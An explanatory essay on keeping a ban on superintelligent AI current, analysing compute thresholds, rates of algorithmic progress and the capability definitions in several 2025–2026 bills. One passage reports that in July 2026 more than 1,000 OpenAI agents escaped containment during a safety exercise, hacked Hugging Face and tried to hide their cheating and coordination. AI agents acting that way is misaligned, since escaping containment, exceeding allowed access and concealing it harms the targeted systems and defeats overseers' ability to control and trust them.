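# Keeping a ban on dangerous AI systems up to date as capabilities change

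## What is a prohibition boundary, and how can it lose its meaning?

A ban's boundary is the test that inspectors, companies and courts use to decide whether a particular technology is forbidden. For most crimes, people give the boundary little thought because the forbidden act changes slowly. Burglary today is much like burglary a century ago. But engineers keep changing the technologies that bans describe, so a boundary that fitted when the law passed may fit badly five years later, even though its wording is the same.

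The problem is now a practical one for AI because campaigners and some legislators want to ban superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing such systems until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Within a year, members of both the US Congress and the UK Parliament had introduced bills to prohibit such development. As of December 2026, neither bill is law.

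In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill, now numbered S. 5493, is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has already begun discussing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only AI that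 designs and builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

The British bill is in an even weaker position. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, wrote the text, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back the bill, but the government declined. Ministers had not ruled out narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

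Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short time to argue for a new law. Bills that start this way seldom get further, because often only bills with priority for debate can progress, according to the tracking site Parallel Parliament. The second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principle, was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) for that day begins with several other members' bills, on housing, cancer and coastal health. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. MPs therefore probably never reached Sobel's bill.

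### The three parts of a ban

Drink-driving law shows the parts. The core prohibition is a general statement that nobody may drive while unfit through drink. Unfitness is hard to prove at the roadside, so since 1967 British law has also used a number, originally 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. That number is the boundary, and it is also a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger itself. The remaining part is the rule for changing the number, which lets ministers do so by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament. In 2014 the Scottish government used such a power to lower the limit in Scotland to 50 milligrams.

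A ban on superintelligence has the same parts. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, opens with a core prohibition, stating that its purpose is "the effective prevention of the development of artificial superintelligence systems" in the United Kingdom. A company lawyer can't tell from that sentence whether next month's project is legal. The law therefore needs a boundary, which could be a list of capabilities no system may have or a cap on the computation used to build one. Because any such list or cap will become outdated, the law also needs a rule about who may revise it and how. The Statement on Superintelligence has a core prohibition and a condition for lifting it but no boundary, so an inspector could not enforce it, though it is sufficient for a petition.

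Keeping the parts separate is useful because agreement on one is no evidence about the others. For example, governments can fully agree that poison gas is forbidden while the list of gases in their treaty is twenty years out of date.

### How a boundary goes wrong

Sometimes dangerous things come to fall outside a prohibition boundary. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit", a phrase that served as a proxy for stationing them in space. The Soviet Union then developed a weapon that would follow an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, so on a strict reading it was never in orbit. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the terms that lawmakers and researchers use for AI, gives this as an example of "governance misspecification", in which a legal term fails to match the goal it stands for, either because the drafters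 misunderstood the technology or because the technology changed after they had finished.

A ban can also fail in the opposite way, by coming to cover harmless systems. This may be the safer mistake for a while, but banning ordinary products creates political opposition. Officials stop enforcing the ban in obviously harmless cases or grant waivers, and eventually the legislature repeals it, which makes the dangerous systems legal too. The legal scholar Ryan Calo traced something similar in American rules on drones and self-driving cars from the early 2010s. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that legislators had defined the machines too broadly or too narrowly, with results ranging from inefficiency to repeal.

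A single boundary can fail in both ways at once. In the 1990s, the US government controlled exports of "high-performance" computers, initially setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary machines soon passed it. Officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, but the controls still became steadily less effective at denying computing power to US adversaries, and they may have harmed the American computer industry.

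Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI law, begins his list of requirements for legal definitions of AI with these two failures, saying that a definition should be neither overinclusive nor underinclusive. It should also be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. These requirements can conflict. For example, a definition based only on a number is precise, but that precision makes it inflexible.

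### Why AI is prone to both failures

The drink-drive limit has lasted since 1967 because the human body has stayed the same, so a given amount of alcohol affects a driver roughly as it did then. People drafting a ban on dangerous AI systems have no similar constant on which to base a limit.

The proxy that lawmakers have reached for most readily is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Training is the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits the data. The unit of count is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind that computers store with a decimal point. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, not a total.) For a standard language model a common rule of thumb is

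training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would get through that in about five weeks if they never slowed down.

Training compute is attractive to a regulator because anyone with the plans can calculate it before training starts, but it doesn't measure the capabilities the ban is meant to address. To measure those, evaluators have to give the model tasks and see how it performs, so they need a model first. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* also sets out some proposed criteria for AI definitions, which include being able to tell before deployment, or even before development, whether a given model falls under the rule. That criterion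 matters a great deal for a ban on *developing* something, because a test that works only on finished systems can't detect a breach until the forbidden system exists. Testing half-trained versions or extrapolating from smaller models helps, but it gives developers only a forecast of what the finished model will be able to do.

Training compute is the wrong thing to measure mainly because of algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a law caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP, so that the model in the example above is illegal. Researchers then find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute. The new model takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is legal, though it is just as dangerous. Developers can also make a model more capable after training, by giving it software tools or more computing time for each answer, and a cap on training compute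 doesn't cover those gains.

The same cap can also come to cover harmless systems. As chips become cheaper, routine commercial projects begin to use an amount of computation that only the richest laboratories could once afford, including specialised projects that nobody considers dangerous.

Defining the boundary by capability avoids this problem but creates others. Del Schlangen, who opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, pointed out in the libertarian magazine Reason that one of the precursor traits it forbids is the ability to automate AI research, and that the sponsors' press release credited today's models with that ability. On this reading, the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The bill would also pause advanced AI, so supporters might reply that it is meant to stop today's leading models. But the ban on precursors would outlast that temporary pause, so Schlangen's point is still a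 warning about the boundary, whatever one thinks of the policy.

A capability boundary can also fail less visibly, through the meaning of its words. Courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which can differ from the experts' meaning and change over time. People tend to stop calling something intelligence once a machine does it, a habit known as the AI effect. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that a regime built on such terms may always treat the "real" thing as imminent and rarely as a product already on sale. A regulator with that habit could apply a ban on superintelligence for years without ever judging that a system falls under it.

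All of this happens fast. In September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, according to tests by the government's AI Security Institute. Most recent models were substantially above that trend (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). At that rate, the length grows about fivefold in one year and about 28-fold in two. This is only one skill, and the doubling may not continue, but a legislature can take two years to amend a statute. The pace may also be rising. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in AI research.

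Waiting for the technology to settle works poorly because of what scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, drafters know too little about a technology to choose the right terms. By the time they know enough, people have built businesses and institutions around it, and changing course is expensive.

### Five designs, and how to judge them

Legislators and treaty negotiators have tried several ways of writing a ban so that its boundary can keep up.

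- A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It forces a decision, though the decision may be to let the ban die while the danger is still there.
- A scheduled review obliges somebody to re-examine the rule at fixed intervals. Some reviewers can change the rule themselves, and others can only write a report for a legislature that is free to ignore it.
- A technical annex is a list or set of values attached to a law or treaty, which the parties can amend by a simpler procedure than the main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, keeps its lists of chemicals in one.
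- An adjustable threshold is a number that a named body may raise or lower without passing a new law or treaty. The British drink-drive limit works this way.
- A capability definition draws the boundary by what a system can do, whatever went into building it. Better methods do not put it out of date, since a dangerous system falls under the ban however cheaply somebody made it, but everything then depends on the tests.

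Real laws often combine several of these. We can judge how well one has worked by checking its record for whether the boundary still separated the dangerous from the harmless some years after the ban began, and how long the update lag was. The update lag is the time from the change that made the boundary wrong, which may come well before anybody complains, to the day a corrected boundary took effect, which may come well after a committee has agreed on it.

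This is a stricter standard than counting revisions. The United States updated its computer controls six times in a decade, about once every 20 months, and they still lost their meaning. A limit that goes unchanged for forty years meets the standard if the danger has stayed where it was. Whether states obey a limit is a separate matter. Syrian government forces violated a correctly placed boundary when they used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, since sarin had been on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists from the beginning.

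Deciding when an update lag began usually takes some judgement, because dangers tend to change gradually and in several respects at once. The date is easier to calculate for a cap on training compute, because researchers have tried to measure how quickly algorithmic progress weakens such a cap.

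## How quickly does a fixed limit on training compute go out of date?

Suppose a law forbids any training run of more than T operations, and a dangerous system would take K operations to train with today's methods, where K is well above T. For now the law works, because nobody can build the system without breaking it. Algorithmic progress then divides the compute needed for that system by some factor g each year. After one year the system takes K ÷ g operations, after two years K ÷ g², and after t years K ÷ gᵗ. The limit fails once this figure has fallen to T. Setting K ÷ gᵗ equal to T and taking logarithms gives the time until that happens:

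t = ln(K ÷ T) ÷ ln(g)

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so that number makes a realistic example. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. If a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ FLOP today, K is 100 times T. Developers could then train the system legally after about 4.2 years if g = 3, or after 2 years if g = 10.

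The same calculation can be applied to existing models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the proposed limit. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit by early 2031 if g = 3, or by the spring of 2028 if g = 10.

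Nobody has built superintelligence, so nobody knows K, the compute needed to build it. Drafters have to guess K and set the limit, T, some way below the guess. The ratio K ÷ T is their safety margin, m. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the limit works until the total fall since the last update reaches m. The longest safe interval between updates is therefore ln(m) ÷ ln(g) years. At g = 3, the compute needed falls 243-fold in five years but only about 1.7-fold in six months.

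| g | Time until a 100-fold margin is gone | Slip in six months | Slip in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years | 1.4-fold | 32-fold |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 1.7-fold | 243-fold |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 3.2-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 20 | 1.5 years | 4.5-fold | 3.2 million-fold |
| 50 | 1.2 years | 7.1-fold | about 310 million-fold |

A wide margin bans training runs far smaller than those considered dangerous. If drafters think 10²⁶ FLOP is dangerous and want to revisit the limit only every five years, they would have to set it at about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, even if g is 3. That is only slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

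The time it takes to update the limit uses up the same margin. With a tenfold margin and g = 3, the limit lasts 2.1 years, so a regulator who needs 18 months to bring a new limit into force has about seven months to notice the problem. At g = 10, the limit lasts one year, and the same regulator's correction arrives at least six months late. If K is really a tenth of what the drafters assumed, the limit fails 2.1 years earlier at g = 3 and one year earlier at g = 10.

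### How fast is algorithmic progress?

Policy papers often take g to be about 3, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) does. The figure comes from a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023 by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They related each model's performance to its size, training data and date, and attributed the improvement that size and data didn't explain to better methods. The study covered only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training, in which developers refine the model afterwards, for example by teaching it to reason through a problem in steps.

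*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports two other estimates close to 3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 from how fast a given level of performance became cheaper among open models, after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is a guess and the other is based on prices, which mostly reflect the cost of running a model. That cost can fall without any change in the cost of training.

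Studies of newer models give higher numbers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a composite index of test scores, it fits a trend line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusted more falls about 60-fold a year, which would halve the compute needed every two months. For the following year, the author expected about a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

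Ho gathered these and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Some come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on one scale of capability. Its main method gives a factor of 6 a year, and an alternative statistical fit gives 20. Looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute gives about 10, though individual cases range from 2 to 400. Ho's best guess, counting post-training, is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but Ho says this guess might change from day to day.

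That interval is very wide, but the time a margin lasts varies less than g does because it depends on the logarithm of g. A 100-fold margin lasts 6.6 years if g is 2 and 1.2 years if g is 50. If drafters choose a margin assuming that g is 3 and it is really 10, the margin will run out in less than half the time they planned for.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the trouble is a lack of data. To place a model on one of these graphs, researchers need to know its training compute, which companies often keep secret, and they need a test that stays informative for years, which few tests do. The slope therefore depends on only a few points. Ho gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold drop repeated every month for a year, g would be 5¹², or about 240 million.

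The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. One of Ho's models assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of Ho's estimate. Companies also tune their AI models to do well on popular tests, which inflates the estimates by an unknown amount.

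Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in that time, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the gap. Developers now filter their text heavily and use other models to write some of it.

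Another possible explanation is that some improvements save more compute at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper's trend line implies a total gain of more than 20,000-fold by 10²³ FLOP from all the improvements studied. Most of this came from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Most of the apparently steady progress may therefore come from these two changes, which became more valuable because compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year.

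If that is right, an effective ban would slow the rate at which its own limit goes out of date, because stopping training runs from growing would also stop the part of g that depends on that growth. But the evidence for this is weak. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. Some improvements also work at any size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, which sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in common use.

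The right value of g also depends on whether anyone has already built a system with the capability in question. MIRI's estimate is for catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Part of that fall comes from developers learning from the stronger model that had the capability first. A limit of 10²⁴ is far below the compute used to train some existing models, so catch-up rates are the right ones for estimating how long the limit would keep developers from reproducing those models. Developers of superintelligence would have no stronger model to learn from, so the limit may prevent it for longer.

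### The same limit catches more models every year

Better methods let developers build dangerous systems with less compute than a fixed limit allows, while bigger budgets and cheaper chips push ordinary systems over it. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. If chips keep improving at that rate, a training run of a fixed size will cost about a seventh as much in five years.

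Epoch AI's latest count lists 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model to pose "systemic risk". Another 22 may also have reached that level. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number today must be considerably higher. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶). Epoch records a third, Grok 4, elsewhere.

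These counts are rougher than they look. When a company gives no details, Epoch often estimates the compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In Epoch's wider database, *AI Models*, a "confident" figure is accurate to within a factor of 3 and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 30, so a figure like that would be of little use to a prosecutor.

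Forecasts suggest that the number of models above a fixed threshold will still grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Both forecasts were made with rules in mind that require extra work from developers. Under a ban, the same counts would roughly measure how many projects the law would stop, and many of those projects would produce models no more capable than products people already use.

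Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either raise a fixed compute threshold over time or cope with a large number of models above it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is concerned with catastrophic systems, says that governments must lower the threshold as methods improve. Each is right about one way a fixed threshold fails, but a regulator can't correct both failures with a single number. Once some dangerous systems take less compute to train than some harmless ones, no threshold can separate the two groups, so raising it would miss more dangerous systems and lowering it would cover more harmless ones.

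A limit also can't go down forever. Scher and colleagues' draft requires no approval or monitoring for training runs below 10²² FLOP. By the formula, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fall below that threshold after 8.4 years at g = 3, or 4 years at g = 10. According to *The Closing Window*, controlling compute would probably no longer be feasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

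### What training compute leaves out

A cap on training compute also misses what a model gains from extra computing time for each answer, which it can spend on a long chain of reasoning or on many attempts, keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can do more work on each answer. The effect itself is real. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some tests.

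Distillation is another gap. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, called the teacher, and the small model gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute. Researchers normally count only the compute used to train the small model itself. A law could also count the teacher's compute, but then a harmless small model would exceed the limit because of its teacher.

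Reusing existing models has much the same effect. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, point out that developers can start from an existing model, borrow parts of one, or enlarge one, without repeating the training somebody else has already done. The law could count all the training that led to a model, including the training of any earlier models it was built from. That would help if the original developer still controlled the earlier model, but not much if anyone can download it and its history is hard to trace.

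A more capable model can take less compute to train than its predecessor. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier the same year, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A limit set between the two amounts would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.

### Is compute a good enough proxy?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. A rule that relies on compute will therefore miss dangerous small models and burden harmless large ones.

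In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Training compute suits that purpose because it is known in advance, is hard to reduce without giving up capability, and rises with cost, so small firms escape the burden. Heim and Koessler did not think compute alone should decide what a developer has to do. Pistillo, Heim and others took a similar view in a longer study, accepting, in Ansari's summary, that regulators must also test capabilities and watch what happens after release.

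The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and later evidence partly supports both. Hooker's point about change has held up well. If methods improve between twofold and fiftyfold a year, the same amount of compute can train a more capable model each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, scores much higher than GPT-3 on a standard knowledge test, although the two used about the same amount of training compute.

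Epoch AI's attempt to infer training compute from test scores gives Heim and Koessler some support. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small when models differ by factors of thousands and suggests that compute and scores are closely linked. But Epoch got that result by excluding models less efficient than Meta's Llama-3 family, and it did not try the method on reasoning models. Compute seems to be a decent guide to capability when models come from the same generation and work in the same way, and a poor one otherwise. That is good enough for a regulator sorting this year's models, but not for a law that has to keep the same compute limit for ten years.

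Measurements of training compute are also less reliable in practice than in principle. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report.

However, Heim and Koessler were defending compute only as a filter, and that matters most for a ban. When a filter catches a harmless model, officials review it and let it go. If a compute limit is the whole boundary of a ban, there is no such review, so a harmless project above the limit is illegal, while a dangerous one below it is legal and might never be examined. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore doesn't extend to this use of compute, and they never said it did. Scher and colleagues' draft partly addresses the problem with a monitored band from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, where developers need approval.

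*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It recommended that lawmakers plan to update a threshold's value and to replace the metric itself if it stops working.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping a compute limit but updating it through measurement. Regulators would run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. They could then observe g instead of forecasting it. However, they would learn of each improvement only after somebody had used it, and an effective ban would leave them with fewer new models to test. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the limit would still need a substantial safety margin because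 the tests are imprecise.

### Slowing the erosion by restricting research

Governments could try to reduce g. Even partial success would make a fixed limit last much longer. A 100-fold margin that lasts 2 years at g = 10 would last 4.2 years at g = 3, about 11 years at g = 1.5 and about 25 years at g = 1.2.

Besides limiting training, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It makes exceptions for safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that training runs in the monitored band use only approved methods, perhaps from a published list, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable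 because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the necessary skills, and because states already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Research into training models with less compute would be hard to verify. Large training runs take thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. Developing a more efficient method may take only a few people and some small experiments, which could stay below 10²² FLOP, where nobody would be monitoring. Inspectors might still use the list of approved methods to catch the new method when somebody used it on a larger scale, but by then it would already exist and could spread.

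The argument from small numbers may also weaken as AI systems take over more of the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that algorithmic progress comes mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which developers may be able to automate fairly early. On about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed a piece of work that Epoch AI classed as very high effort. A year later the share had risen to about 8%, which Epoch treats as a sign that AI is helping. If a few people with many AI agents can do the work of a large laboratory, counting and interviewing experts will reveal less.

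A ban on research also raises legal and moral objections, because it restricts what people may investigate and publish. In some countries it would face a constitutional challenge. In 1999 a US appeals court held that the government's licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Defenders of a research ban can point to US law, which has controlled information about nuclear weapons design since 1946. But few people need to know how to design a warhead, whereas cheaper training also benefits hospitals, universities and small companies, and saves electricity.

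The hardest part of a research ban may be defining which research it forbids. If Ho is right that much of the progress comes from better data, a ban on new algorithms would miss that progress, while a ban on anything that makes training more efficient would cover people whose job is cleaning text. The definition will also go out of date as researchers find kinds of improvement that the drafters did not anticipate.

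## Can a ban be defined by what a system can do?

A capability definition applies to a system however its developer built it, so training methods that need less compute do not weaken it as they weaken a compute limit. A harmless system, such as a weather model, also stays legal even if training it takes 10²⁷ operations.

The general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty has a similar advantage. It bans chemicals by purpose, so it covers poisons missing from the treaty's lists. But while a chemist can identify sarin in a sample, nobody has a comparable test for superintelligence. To enforce a ban based on capability, somebody has to prove what the system can do. How hard that is depends on the ban's wording, which is very different in each of four drafts from 2025 and 2026.

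### Four drafts

MIRI's draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, defines superintelligence as any AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, describe it more conventionally as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

Read literally, the treaty's definition of superintelligence leaves out a system that could take permanent control of every government but could not kill everybody. The definition also depends on the state of the world, not only on the AI. A system that could wipe out humanity with an engineered virus today might fail in ten years if governments had stockpiled vaccines and improved air filtering. It would then no longer count as a superintelligence, although the system itself had not changed. The drafters call their definition operational, which normally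 means that it comes with a way to check whether something qualifies, but nobody could safely test whether a system can kill everybody.

The Sanders–Casar bill changed between its announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's summary of the planned bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (3 September 2026), defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system would also qualify if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level, or if it could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

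The version they introduced on 23 September seems to cover less. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ban now applies to a system only if it beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or can destroy or disempower humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also describes the test as exceeding human ability. Dropping "match" makes a large difference because the industry calls AI that only matches people artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to Roll Call's report on the bill, superintelligence generally means something beyond AGI.

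As reported, the new wording still leaves open which humans the system has to beat. An average adult can't read an X-ray, translate Portuguese or write a compiler, so a model could beat the average adult at most such tasks and still lose to a specialist at every one. "Most domains" is just as uncertain. If contract, tax and family law count as three domains instead of one, a model that is good with documents gets closer to a majority.

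Section 3 of ControlAI's British bill covers an AI system that could seriously harm national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill does not compare machines with people, so a court would not have to decide what intelligence is. British judges already hear cases about damage to national security, such as those over leaked official secrets.

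However, the definition also covers machines that few people would call superintelligent. The bill counts a system as AI if it can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A swarm of self-steering drones that could overwhelm the police might therefore count as superintelligence, even if it could do nothing else. Later in the bill, a system has a capability "independently" only if people play no meaningful part in directing it. Section 3 omits this condition, so a hacking tool that helped a hostile state evade the intelligence services could count as superintelligence even if people were in charge of it throughout.

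Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced the oldest of these drafts, S. 2938, in September 2025. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sets three conditions, and a superintelligence must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
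- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It has the potential to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

Requiring all three conditions excludes the drone swarm and a brilliant system that only answers questions. The last condition is hard to interpret. The words "potential" and "plausibly" make it easy to meet, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove an unprecedented risk to humanity.

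The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which among other tasks would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence. The bill does not ban superintelligence, so no prosecutor would have to apply its definition. If that definition is too broad, Congress receives an alarming report it didn't need, whereas the same mistake in a criminal ban could send someone to prison.

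### Applying the definitions to one model

OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Almost certainly not | Whether it could kill everybody |
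| Sanders–Casar, as announced | Probably | How many tasks make a "broad range" |
| Sanders–Casar, as introduced | Unclear | Which people it has to beat, and at what |
| UK bill | Possibly | How much damage it could do, and whether human help counts |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Possibly | Whether it could change itself and escape control |

If Brockman is right, the sponsors' announced definition would already have covered a model released that same day. An executive's remark about a new product is weak evidence because it is partly advertising. Still, it would be hard for the company's lawyers to argue in court that the model was less capable than its president had suggested. The remark matters less under the bill as introduced, which requires a model to exceed people, not just equal them.

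The best evidence on the British definition is an incident from July 2026. During a safety exercise, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to hide their cheating and coordination, Axios reported. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Astra was released after the incident, but a newer model is unlikely to be much worse at hacking. A prosecutor could argue that agents able to do this to a company could also do it to a police force. The defence could reply that a break-in at one company falls far short of serious damage to national security, and that evading OpenAI's staff is easier than evading an intelligence service.

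The same incident suggests that recent models meet the Hawley–Blumenthal condition on autonomy, and Brockman's remark is relevant to the condition on human performance. The condition on self-modification is harder to judge. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill said that today's models can automate AI research. Even if they can, a model that helps engineers design its successor has not changed its own functions, and it may have done nothing to escape control.

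Astra clearly falls outside the MIRI definition, because hacking one company is far short of killing everybody. Scher and colleagues also say they want people to keep access to current, beneficial AI applications.

The definitions can't be ranked from strict to lenient. The drone swarm would qualify only under the British bill. A system that was better than any scientist but could only answer questions would be a superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar bill but not the Hawley–Blumenthal one.

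### Finding out what a model can do

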